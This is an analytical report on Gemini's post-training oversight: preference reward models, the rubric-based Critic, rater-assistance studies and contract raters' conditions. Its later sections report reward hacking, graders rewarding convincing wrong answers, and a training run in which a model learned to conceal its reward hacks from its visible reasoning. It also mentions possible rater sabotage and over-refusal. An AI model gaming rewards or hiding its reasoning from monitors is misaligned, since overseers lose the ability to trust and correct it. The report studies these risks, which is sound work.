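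People then give feedback on the responses, often by comparing several candidates for the same prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and developers can apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each. The word "often" suggests that some feedback takes another form, perhaps ratings of single responses as for Gemini 1.0. In the description, humans judge answers only at this step, so AI help for raters would belong here.

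Finally, the DRM "amortizes" the preference data, meaning that it spreads the cost of collecting the data over many uses. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, if Google paid $5 each for 100,000 comparisons, or $500,000 in total, and the DRM then scored 100 million answers, the human judgement behind each score would cost half a cent. Each score is only a prediction of what raters would choose, though, and the DRM spreads the raters' mistakes across those answers along with their knowledge.

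Google runs evaluations continuously during reinforcement learning to watch for problems with safety and other measures. Google does not say how much weight the DRM's score carries relative to the Critic's. The Critic might compensate for some of the DRM's faults, for example if the Critic's rubric penalised padding. Google can revise that rubric without collecting new data. The DRM, however, learns from preference data, so changing what it has learned about raters generally means collecting or selecting comparisons again.

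The human part of this process had changed little in outline since Gemini 1.0. In both cases, Google chose prompts, sampled several responses, asked people for feedback and trained a reward model to predict their preferences. The clearest addition is the Critic, which makes training less dependent on raters but does not help them better understand what they are rating.

### Gemini 3 and later models

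The model cards cover the subject much more briefly. The Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview card, updated on 9 May 2025, lists "human preference and tool-use data" among the post-training data. The Deep Think card of August 2025 has the same phrase. According to that card, Google also trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques that can use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. A program can check the answers to some tasks of this kind, so a rater's preference is not always necessary.

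Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data, and no longer names tool-use data separately. This may only be a new way of sorting the same material. The card still includes reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback among the safety measures, so human preferences presumably continued to shape the rewards, but Google does not describe how it collected the comparisons.

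The preferences used to train Gemini 3 Pro may also have influenced later models. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest of the Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on Gemini 3 Pro, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated on 2 July 2026. If the raters for Gemini 3 Pro had a blind spot that later training did not correct, the newer models could have inherited it. Google also used models from the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic training data, which could indirectly reflect the raters' preferences without any new comparisons.

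The term "human-preference data" does not make clear whose preferences Google means. In the July 2026 summary, Google says it trains AI models on users' chats with the Gemini app, and that its other data include datasets obtained directly from its workforce. It does not connect either source with preference data. The term could refer to comparisons by paid raters, as in the account of Gemini 1.0, but it might also include employees' comparisons or users' reactions. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* likewise finds that Google does not fully state how it acquires its data.

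In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google places model training first among the safety and security mitigations, ahead of safeguards that act while the model is in use.

### AI help in the comparisons

The first test for amplified oversight is whether AI help improves a human judgement. In the process Google describes for Gemini 2.5, models supply some of the prompts and all of the responses, and another model learns from the raters' choices, but none of these roles involves advising a rater. Google's accounts of preference collection for Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 do not mention critiques, search results or any other AI-made help for raters. On the evidence scale, training a reward model on human preferences is described in production training, but AI help for the raters is not.

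Two phrases leave open the possibility that AI helped the human raters. For Gemini 1.0, Google mentioned a process for acquiring "human-AI feedback", which might mean feedback from people and AI systems together or just people's feedback on AI answers. The Gemini 2.5 report says the model was used to assist with quality control, and explicitly includes reward modelling. A model could, for instance, flag a doubtful comparison, explain the problem and send the comparison back to the rater for a second look, which would count as this kind of help.

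It could also delete comparisons that disagree with most of the others. This might make the data more consistent but worsen the raters' influence. In the payment software example, the one rater who noticed the security flaw disagreed with the other nine, so this filter would throw out the most valuable judgement in the set.

Comparing responses helps raters a little in noticing flaws they would otherwise miss. A rater who knows nothing about ibuprofen may see no problem with an answer that says only "yes" until the next answer mentions stomach bleeding. But this help is accidental, because two responses from the same model may well share an error, and neither is rewarded for pointing out a flaw in the other. If two drafts of the factory contract both limit the seller's liability to twelve months, comparing them will not draw the lawyer's attention to that clause.

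In one evaluation of Gemini 1.0, Google gave raters a list of the separate instructions in a complicated prompt and had them judge whether the response followed each one. Gemini Advanced, the version with the largest 1.0 model, followed about 87% of the individual instructions but all of them in only about 54% of responses. Checking instructions one at a time probably makes an omission harder to overlook. However, Google used the procedure to evaluate the model, and it does not say that an AI prepared the lists.

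The last test is whether honest help wins over misleading help. Raters choose between responses, and reinforcement learning makes the kind they prefer more common. Accuracy should usually be an advantage when raters can check the content, but when they can't, a confident, well-written error can beat a correct answer that admits uncertainty. Google doesn't describe a second model that is rewarded for exposing such errors, or a trial of how often raters fall for them. Without either, there is little reason to expect the DRM to favour the honest answer when raters find a comparison too hard to judge.

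## Helping human raters: DeepMind's experiments and Gemini's raters

Google's accounts of preference collection for Gemini mention no AI help for raters, but Google DeepMind had a Rater Assist Team working on such help. The team wanted people and AI together to judge AI outputs better than either could alone, which researchers call human–AI complementarity. This is a stricter goal than making raters more accurate. If the AI judges better alone than raters do with its help, the developer would get more accurate ratings by leaving the raters out. The bug-finding critic built by McAleese and colleagues did not meet this goal. It outperformed individual people, but Jain and colleagues point out that people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

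### Assistance and hybridisation

In the July 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers described the team's test case, an AI assistant that searches the web and writes a report for people who check facts. The team chose fact-checking because people already find it hard and because its right answers are arguably less subjective than judgements of quality. The team's raters were weaker fact-checkers than the assistant, and the assistant was weaker than experts. The team hoped that raters and the assistant, working together, could reach the experts' level.

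Bridgers had no results to share yet but was already worried about misplaced trust. An assistant can raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate when it is wrong. Raters can also trust it too little and reject good advice.

In December 2024 Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described two methods. Rater assistance gives human raters help from an AI, such as a critique, before they decide. Hybridisation combines judgements that human and AI raters have made separately, for instance by choosing which to use for each item. Several members of the team also co-wrote the 2025 approach, which has a short passage on complementarity. The passage treats the design of an assistant as a problem of human-computer interaction, and warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may defer to the AI every time.

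Hybridisation can work even when people are the weaker raters. Suppose an AI rates 1,000 answers. It is confident about 700 and gets 95% of those right, but it gets only 60% of the other 300 right. People get 80% right in each group.

- The AI alone is right on 665 + 180 = 845 answers, or 84.5%.
- People alone are right on 800, or 80%.
- If the AI rates the 700 and people rate the 300, they are right on 665 + 240 = 905, or 90.5%.

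The combination does better because the AI's confidence indicates which answers it is more likely to rate wrongly. If the developer instead picked 300 answers at random for people to rate, the total would be about 832, which is worse than using the AI alone.

If an assistant raised people's accuracy on the 300 difficult answers from 80% to 85%, the total would rise to 920. But if its explanations were so convincing that people always adopted the AI's verdict, they would get only 60% of those answers right. The total would then fall back to 845, the same as without the 300 human ratings the developer had paid for.

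It is disputed whether people will still have something to add as AI improves. Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep human raters. People and AI may continue to have different weaknesses, which would make the two together harder to fool. An AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings, whereas society has long experience of guarding against untrustworthy people. Finally, they argue that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about what people prefer.

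A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues rejected that last argument, writing that people give different answers in different contexts and may disagree with their own answer when asked about it. The objection seems right for quick ratings. Amplified oversight is defined in terms of the judgement a person would reach with unlimited reflection, and a rater's first answer can differ from that even on a question of taste. This doesn't mean an AI would know the considered answer better, though the commenter expects AI to become good at predicting what people would say in new situations.

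### The fact-verification study

Jain and colleagues tested both methods in an October 2025 paper. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the app was still called Bard. Raters, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. A representative claim, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The researchers took as correct the majority verdict of three raters from a pool specially trained in fact-checking.

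The team built its AI fact-checker by fine-tuning a pretrained Gemini 1.5 Pro on demonstrations written by skilled raters. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence, selects quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. A program rejects any output with a quotation that does not appear word for word in the search results.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and threw out badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the AI's rating and the share of outputs that agreed with it as its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the AI would rate it accurate with 61% confidence. These confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

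The human raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The team selected them for general competence but not for skill in fact-checking. In the first experiment, 475 people rated the sentences without AI help, and the analysis used about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

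Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers used the human majority verdict for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so people contributed about 30 extra correct verdicts out of 1,918.

The gain is small but statistically significant. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it is. However, the method also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds, so the result does not depend on that choice.

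### What the raters saw

The team then asked which kind of help would make people more accurate on the 280 sentences that had been difficult for the AI. It set up ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual ratings in three of the groups, which illustrate the main pattern. The last two columns split the results by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

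| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% figure can be calculated from the others in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on the sentences. Jain and colleagues also report 69.3% in one place for the group without help, but the two parts of that row average 67.3%.

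Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did much worse than people with no help. They over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had told them that the fact-checker could make mistakes and had put a warning above its output. Adding the AI's confidence did not solve the problem, and raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also over-relied on the AI.

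Showing the search results and quotations without the AI's conclusions was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong, probably because raters can judge for themselves what a quotation proves, and a quotation may be sound even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7% accuracy), so the AI's useful contribution seems to have been picking out the relevant passages.

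One group saw two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they did not benefit from it either, and their accuracy was 64.9%. The model had no training in arguing for both sides, and the raters read twice as much text as in the next-longest version, so the result is weak evidence of how much a better debate could help.

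The quotations are the clearest case so far of AI help that improves human judgement. But Jain and colleagues do not report separately how often raters caught the inaccurate sentences, so the study does not show whether the quotations helped people catch errors they would otherwise have missed. There is also little reason to think that honest help would prevail over misleading help. The program that checks quotations stops the model from inventing them, but the model could still select real quotations that give a false impression, which nobody trained it to try.

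Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI. The researchers doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, raters offered this bonus were 67.1% accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong, compared with 61.4% for raters without the bonus. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed it when it was wrong. All forms of help also made people take longer over each sentence, so a developer with a fixed budget would get fewer ratings.

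### Practice and the value of help

The study's best result came from combining hybridisation with assistance. The team showed 264 people the search results and quotations for the 280 difficult sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5% of them. Adding the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

Practice, rather than the quotations, could account for much of the two-point gain, as Jain and colleagues suggest. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, and raters were improving with practice. In a later round, with about 471 people for each version, unassisted individuals reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. On the 280 difficult sentences they reached 74.1%, very close to the 75.1% that individuals had managed with quotations in the combined experiment.

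In that later round, routing still worked, bringing accuracy to 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so the quotations no longer made a real difference. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, was now harmful overall and reduced individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Routing is therefore the more robust finding. The benefit of assistance depended on who was rating, which matters for Gemini because Google may use better-trained raters than the newcomers in the first experiments. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity changes as raters and models improve, so developers will have to keep adapting the help.

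### Harder tasks and stronger models

Jain led two follow-up studies in 2026, both with largely academic teams outside Google. The results were less encouraging.

In May 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared more than 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. For the routing test, they left out one dataset that the AI had nearly mastered. Routing by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. In the invented example, routing by confidence would be close to picking 300 answers at random.

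Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People had mostly learned the answer from the AI and had not become much better at correcting it.

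Another method split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those the AI was unsure about. It improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that needed a web search, but did not improve it on the three deception datasets. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI's smaller questions covered what a conversation was about rather than whether someone in it was being deceptive. A clause-by-clause check of the factory contract could fail in the same way.

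The second follow-up, from October 2026, used tasks closer to the oversight of AI, such as spotting lies by a model or deciding whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. They defined the possible gain and loss from using people's answers as follows:

Opportunity = P(human right and AI wrong)

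Risk = P(human wrong and AI right)

A perfect router would pick a correct answer whenever the AI or the human majority had one. Its accuracy would be the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, and it would beat the better of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. With Anthropic's Sonnet model as the AI, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and the human majority on 62.5%, so a perfect router would have been right on 78.0%.

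This is a lot of room for improvement. There was less when the researchers paired Sonnet with Google's Gemini instead of with people, because the two models' errors overlapped more. A perfect choice between the two models would have been right less often than a perfect choice between a model and people.

In practice, routers achieved almost none of the possible improvement. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human rating. Even when they chose the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better of the human and AI answers.

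Assistance made the human ratings less useful as a check. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% after seeing three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons. The researchers had shuffled the candidates and hidden the model's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to it. But when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters on a lie-detection dataset picked the right candidate only 11% of the time. On a set of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with it. This last result is especially worrying for amplified oversight, because the help is meant to keep raters from letting unsafe plans through.

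Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups of ratings without establishing that the help caused the differences. Their assistants worked without web search, even on two datasets where the standalone models could use it, which may partly explain why raters did worse with help on factual questions. Neither follow-up tested quotations without conclusions, the help that had worked in 2025. Shi and colleagues recommend that future work start with that kind of help.

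An assistant that shows raters its conclusions can make their ratings look better on average while removing the independent judgement the developer wanted from them. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn the assistant's mistakes as though people had endorsed them.

### The people who rate Gemini

Most of the participants in these studies came from Prolific. Much of the public information about the people who rate Gemini for a living comes from journalists, who rely heavily on accounts from contractors and union organisers.

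Google gets many of its raters through outside companies. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, but the actual number is not public.

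In 2023 GlobalLogic began hiring "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher who was one of the first 25, graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. A former GlobalLogic worker on Gemini told The Christian Science Monitor that the job was like correcting a paper a high-school student had plagiarised from the internet.

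The rules for these contractors changed in December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. TechCrunch had seen internal guidance. Raters had previously been told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they could no longer skip prompts because they required specialised knowledge. They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent.

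One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better. Skipping followed the same logic as hybridisation, with the rater's own confidence determining who should judge. Under the new rule, a rater who knows nothing about computer security might have to compare the two versions of the bank's payment software, and could fairly judge only how clearly each is laid out. If the rater prefers the tidy version with the security flaw, the note about expertise would let Google discount that preference or ask an expert as well. Whether Google does either is not public.

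Google defended the change, saying that accuracy need not suffer because raters would assess only what they understood and could still give feedback on things such as formatting. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), Google spokesperson Shira McNamara also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help Google measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work.

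Taken at face value, this means that the ratings are used to evaluate Gemini, not to train it. A mistaken rating could then mislead Google about Gemini's quality without teaching Gemini the mistake. But the word "directly" may not rule out indirect influence through the reward model, which is trained on human preferences according to Google's reports. Those preferences may instead come from other raters, since McNamara was speaking about people who work on many Google products. The statement also covers only ratings. Contractors say they also rewrite answers, which can serve as examples in supervised fine-tuning.

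### Turnover and automatic rating

Contractors describe working conditions that would make it hard to keep experienced raters. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises a WIRED investigation into layoffs in August 2025. GlobalLogic had expanded to as many as 2,000 super raters, partly through subcontractors. Its own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while workers hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Some of those laid off believed they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay and conditions. One said the company's stated reason was a "ramp-down on the project". Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* also reports an allegation that GlobalLogic had gradually replaced experienced raters with cheaper ones.

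A Google spokesperson told WIRED that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions.

None of this reporting measures the quality of the ratings. In the fact-verification study, unassisted raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained experience. That was a bigger change than any AI help produced in their overall accuracy on the difficult sentences. If Google's contractors often lose experienced raters, keeping them might improve Gemini's feedback more than a new AI assistant would. Raters may also be losing help from one another. Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic had barred content moderators from asking each other too many questions while expecting them to be 97% accurate.

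According to Goreja, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a Google AI system that could take over their work, and some raters feared they were training their own replacements. Such a system would replace raters rather than assist them. It could be part of hybridisation if it handled the items it could rate with high confidence and people judged the rest, but the accounts do not describe such a division.

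Jain and colleagues make the general idea plausible when they write that human input is used to train AI raters, and human judgements to evaluate them, "as is the case today". They do not say which AI raters they mean, or whether those raters help to train Gemini.

There is no public evidence that Gemini's raters see AI-made critiques or evidence when they supply preferences for training. Jain and colleagues used Gemini's answers and built their assistant from a Gemini model, but they do not report that any of the resulting ratings went into training Gemini. They say only that their findings could improve evaluations of factual accuracy, and that some of their Prolific raters had also worked on factuality tasks for other teams. On the evidence scale, both rater assistance and hybridisation count as published research only. The contractors' accounts describe grading, rewriting and writing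 instructions and do not mention an assistant, but most of them are about pay and job security, so a contractor who used one might have had no reason to mention it.

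## Model-based graders: the Critic, generative rewards and automatic checks

Google has several ways to grade Gemini's answers without a human rater. The best documented is the Critic, a language model that supplies part of the reward in reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback (RL*F). Google also uses automatic checks and what it calls generative rewards. These graders can score far more answers than people could read, but people may not notice their mistakes.

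### How the Critic grades an answer

The Critic grades answers against what Google calls "pre-defined rubrics", which are lists of criteria. It receives its instructions as text when it grades, so Google doesn't first have to train it on examples of good and bad answers.

The Critic presumably takes in a user's prompt, Gemini's response and the rubric, and returns a grade. Google gives no example of a rubric, but its safety policies and its goals for helpfulness suggest what one might contain. For the question about ibuprofen and wine, an invented rubric could have three criteria:

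- The answer agrees with medical consensus.
- It answers the question, unless no safe answer exists.
- It makes no assumptions about why the user is asking.

The first criterion follows from Google's policy against medical advice that contradicts consensus. The other two follow from Google's goals for Gemini to help the user and assume good intent. An answer that warns about stomach bleeding would meet all three. A bare "yes" would fail the first, and a lecture about the user's drinking would fail the third.

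This rubric doesn't state the medical consensus, so the Critic has to supply it. If the Critic wrongly treats ibuprofen and alcohol as safe together, it will give the bare "yes" full marks. Google could add the facts to the rubric, but only for questions someone had anticipated.

People can shape the grades by writing the rubric beforehand and revising it afterwards. Google does not say who writes the Critic's rubrics. The judges in its automated red teaming use policies that experts supplied or that Gemini drafted and people reviewed, and the Critic's rubrics may be written in a similar way. Someone could then change a rubric after a bad result in the evaluations that run during training. Google does not mention anyone checking individual grades in its account of RL*F.

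### What the Critic saves

Google says Critics have the advantage of needing no additional data and letting developers improve the rubric offline, which probably means outside a training run. Developers could grade a set of saved answers under both the old rubric and a new one, then read the answers whose grades changed.

A Critic is attractive under the 2025 approach's fixed supervision budget because it uses computing power instead of raters' time. It may also ease the limit on the quality of feedback. For example, a pharmacologist who can't rate a million answers about medicines could help write one rubric for grading them. The 2025 approach explicitly allows for graders of this type, on the grounds that language models have become good enough for developers to simply prompt them for oversight.

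A rubric can also provide more information per judgement. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information, and in its 2025 approach Google DeepMind suggests asking for corrections or comments instead. Five yes-or-no criteria could provide up to five bits about one answer. Much of that information would be lost if the Critic reduced its findings to one number before they were used in training, and Google does not say what form the grades take.

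Gemini's refusals show why a developer might want a standard that is easy to revise. Google found that the Gemini 2.0 models were much safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests. It then focused on making Gemini 2.5 more helpful. The table compares two of the newer models with Gemini 1.5 Flash on Google's automated evaluations.

| Change from Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
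|---|---|---|
| Policy violations in English text | down 12.7% | down 8.2% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | down 13.2% | up 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered the lost helpfulness and kept most of the reduction in violations. Google could have encouraged this by adding a criterion about needless refusals to a rubric. To do the same through the Data Reward Model (DRM), it would have needed comparisons in which raters preferred useful answers to refusals. But Google does not separate the Critic's contribution from that of the DRM or supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

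### Automatic checks

When a program can check an answer, Google can use a verifiable reward instead of a model's grade. Google presents these rewards as a way to make feedback more scalable.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right three times. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, for an average of 0.375. A common training method subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.625 for the correct attempts and −0.375 for the wrong ones. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Google does not name the algorithm it uses, so its calculation may differ.

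A verifiable reward does not depend on whether an answer sounds convincing, but it only covers what the check tests. In the bank payment software example, unit tests might confirm that every payment reaches the right account and still miss the security flaw. Someone has to think to test for the flaw, much as someone has to think to include it in a rubric.

### Generative rewards

Google mentions "model-based generative rewards" in its account of Gemini 2.5 but does not define the term. In the research literature, a generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a verdict, while a conventional reward model outputs only a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that generative reward models can assess tasks no simple rule can check, such as role-play.

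A model that reasons in writing can also use more computation on harder cases, whereas a conventional reward model uses about the same amount on a simple greeting as on code of the same length. Under the 2025 approach, judges could reason for longer, or produce several judgements, when an answer is difficult or important.

The Critic may well be one of Google's generative rewards, since it is a language model that grades answers. But developers can also train generative reward models on human preferences. If Google did so, some of its generative rewards would be more like the DRM than like a model that follows a rubric.

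Google uses Gemini for quality control, which in reinforcement learning might include finding prompts with faulty automatic checks, such as a mathematics problem with the wrong solution on file. This would improve the feedback Gemini is trained on, but it wouldn't help a person judge an answer. Using one model at several stages would also let its mistakes enter training at several points. If Gemini tends to miss a certain security flaw, it may approve examples with that flaw during SFT and then, if the Critic is also a Gemini model, give high grades to answers that contain it.

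### When both scores favour the wrong answer

Google does not say how it combines the scores of the DRM and the Critic. A weighted sum is the simplest possibility:

reward = w × DRM score + (1 − w) × Critic score

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Gemini writes two versions of the payment software. One is tidy but has the hidden security flaw, while the other is plain and correct. Suppose also that the DRM has learned from raters who liked tidy code, and that the Critic's rubric rewards clear structure and good comments.

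| Version | DRM score | Critic score | Reward if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, with a hidden flaw | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Plain and correct | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

The flawed version leads by 0.1 + 0.1w. The lead is 0.1 if only the Critic counts and 0.2 if only the DRM counts, so every weighting gives the flawed version more reward. Any other rule that gives more reward for higher scores would do the same, because the flawed version scores higher on both.

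The weighting affects the result only once one of the graders detects the flaw. If a better rubric led the Critic to lower its score for the tidy version to 0.5, the correct version would win if w was below 0.6. If raters had seen an AI critique that pointed out such flaws, the DRM might instead give the tidy version 0.3, and the correct version would win if w was above 0.25. A test for the flaw would have an even larger effect. If the correct version scored 1 on the test and the tidy version scored 0, the test would need only about 13% of the total weight for the correct version to win at w = 0.5.

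Using two graders is therefore most useful when they make different mistakes. A Critic with an expert's rubric could correct for raters' preference for tidy code. But developers may be tempted to make a rubric agree with human preferences, which would weaken this protection. OpenAI has published a similar method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. A model writes candidate rubrics, a judge applies them, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics whose verdicts agree best with those of an existing reward model. The model is then shown its earlier attempts and writes new rubrics.

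The resulting rubrics have the advantage of being readable. If the reward model favours long answers, the rubric might include a line that rewards length, and a person could delete it. But an unedited rubric that matched the reward model perfectly would repeat all its mistakes. Google does not say whether it tunes the Critic's rubrics in this way.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba studied how often a model picks the better of two answers but gives a bad reason. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing. In one of their illustrations, two answers explain what caused the French Revolution, and one blames mainly the weakness of Louis XVI. The model calls both answers factually correct and prefers the other one for its structure. The human critic prefers the same answer as the model, but because the one about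 Louis is inaccurate.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26.1% of its correct choices, compared with 33.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a smaller model built as a reward model. On mathematics problems, the models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A wrong method will pick the better of two answers half the time by chance, but it seldom produces the right number.

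Guessing could inflate a grader's accuracy. Suppose a grader can work out the right answer in 60 of 100 comparisons and guesses at random in the other 40. It would get about 80 right, 20 of them by luck.

The measurement has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, so a critique that made a different but valid point could fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparison and was also one of the models tested. The models chose between two answers, whereas the Critic grades against a rubric, which may keep it focused on the right issues. The 26.1% is still a reason not to infer from good verdicts that a grader understands what it is grading, but because of these weaknesses it is not an error rate for the Critic.

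A small test in the same paper gives more direct evidence on whether models can replace people as judges of critiques. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 36. When it instead compared the main points of each critique with those of one written by a person, the result matched the researchers' label for 45. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini improved from 24 to 42. The exact figures are uncertain with only 49 cases, but the models were evidently much better at recognising a good point that a person had already made than at judging a critique without that help.

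### Teaching graders the reasons

Wang and colleagues used this finding to train better graders. A grader earned a reward of 1 for the right choice and a bonus if its critique was close enough to the human one. These graders chose the better answer more often than graders rewarded only for the choice.

Human critiques are costly, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to make a small number go further. They trained a second model on human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair of answers should cover. A third model then checks the grader's critique against the list. If the critique gets m points right, leaves out u and misstates e, its score is:

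q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For the payment software, the list might have four points, including the security flaw. A critique that covers the other three and omits the flaw has m = 3, u = 1 and e = 0, and scores 6/7, or about 0.86. If it instead claims that the code is secure, then u = 0 and e = 1, and the score falls to 6/8, or 0.75. The formula therefore penalizes a false reassurance more than an omission, but it counts all points equally, so a critique that misses the one dangerous flaw still scores well.

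Li and colleagues trained their graders on 60,000 comparisons, only 12,000 of which came with human critiques. The method improved both starting models, one of them a version of Google's Gemma, on all seven benchmarks tested. Another AI model had turned the human critiques into lists of key points, so the lists used as the standard may contain some of its errors.

Rubrics like these are written for a particular pair of answers, whereas Google calls the Critic's rubrics "pre-defined". A list made after seeing the payment software can include its unusual login procedure, but a general rubric for code can only list security as a criterion, so the Critic has to find any specific weaknesses itself.

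### What training does to a grader's mistakes

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers can make a grader look safer than it is, because reinforcement learning makes the wrong answers it accepts more common. Suppose Gemini tries a hard problem 100 times. One answer is correct, ten are wrong but convincing, and 89 are obviously wrong. A grader that rejects only the obviously wrong ones is 90% accurate, but ten of the 11 answers it rewards are wrong, so further training would mostly teach Gemini to write convincing wrong answers.

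The studies of generative reward models contain small examples of this. Wang and colleagues found that scoring critiques by the share of the human's points they mention tended to cause reward hacking. This is probably because a critique can score well by listing every conceivable complaint. Li and colleagues gave no credit for a good critique attached to a wrong choice, because they feared that a grader would learn to earn credit without choosing well. In both cases, the models being trained were themselves graders, which suggests that adding a second grader to check the first does not remove the problem.

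The 2025 approach's partial remedy is to use different techniques for training and for the final assessment. When a judge stops finding bad behaviour during training, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to behave badly in ways the judge misses. For Gemini 2.5, Google had a group outside the development team run the evaluations that informed its release decisions, and withheld the prompts from the developers. This makes it hard to train a model specifically to pass those evaluations, but it would not expose a flaw that both the Critic and the graders in the final evaluations miss.

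A grader that could read Gemini's reasoning as well as its answer might catch more, since a model sometimes mentions a shortcut in its reasoning that the answer conceals. However, a passage from the Gemini 4 Argon report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), suggests that this can backfire. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that trained on the model's written thoughts. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its thoughts rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout. The model had apparently learned to mention its shortcuts less often while continuing to take them. The 2025 approach describes this danger when it advises caution about training against a monitor.

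### The Critic after Gemini 2.5

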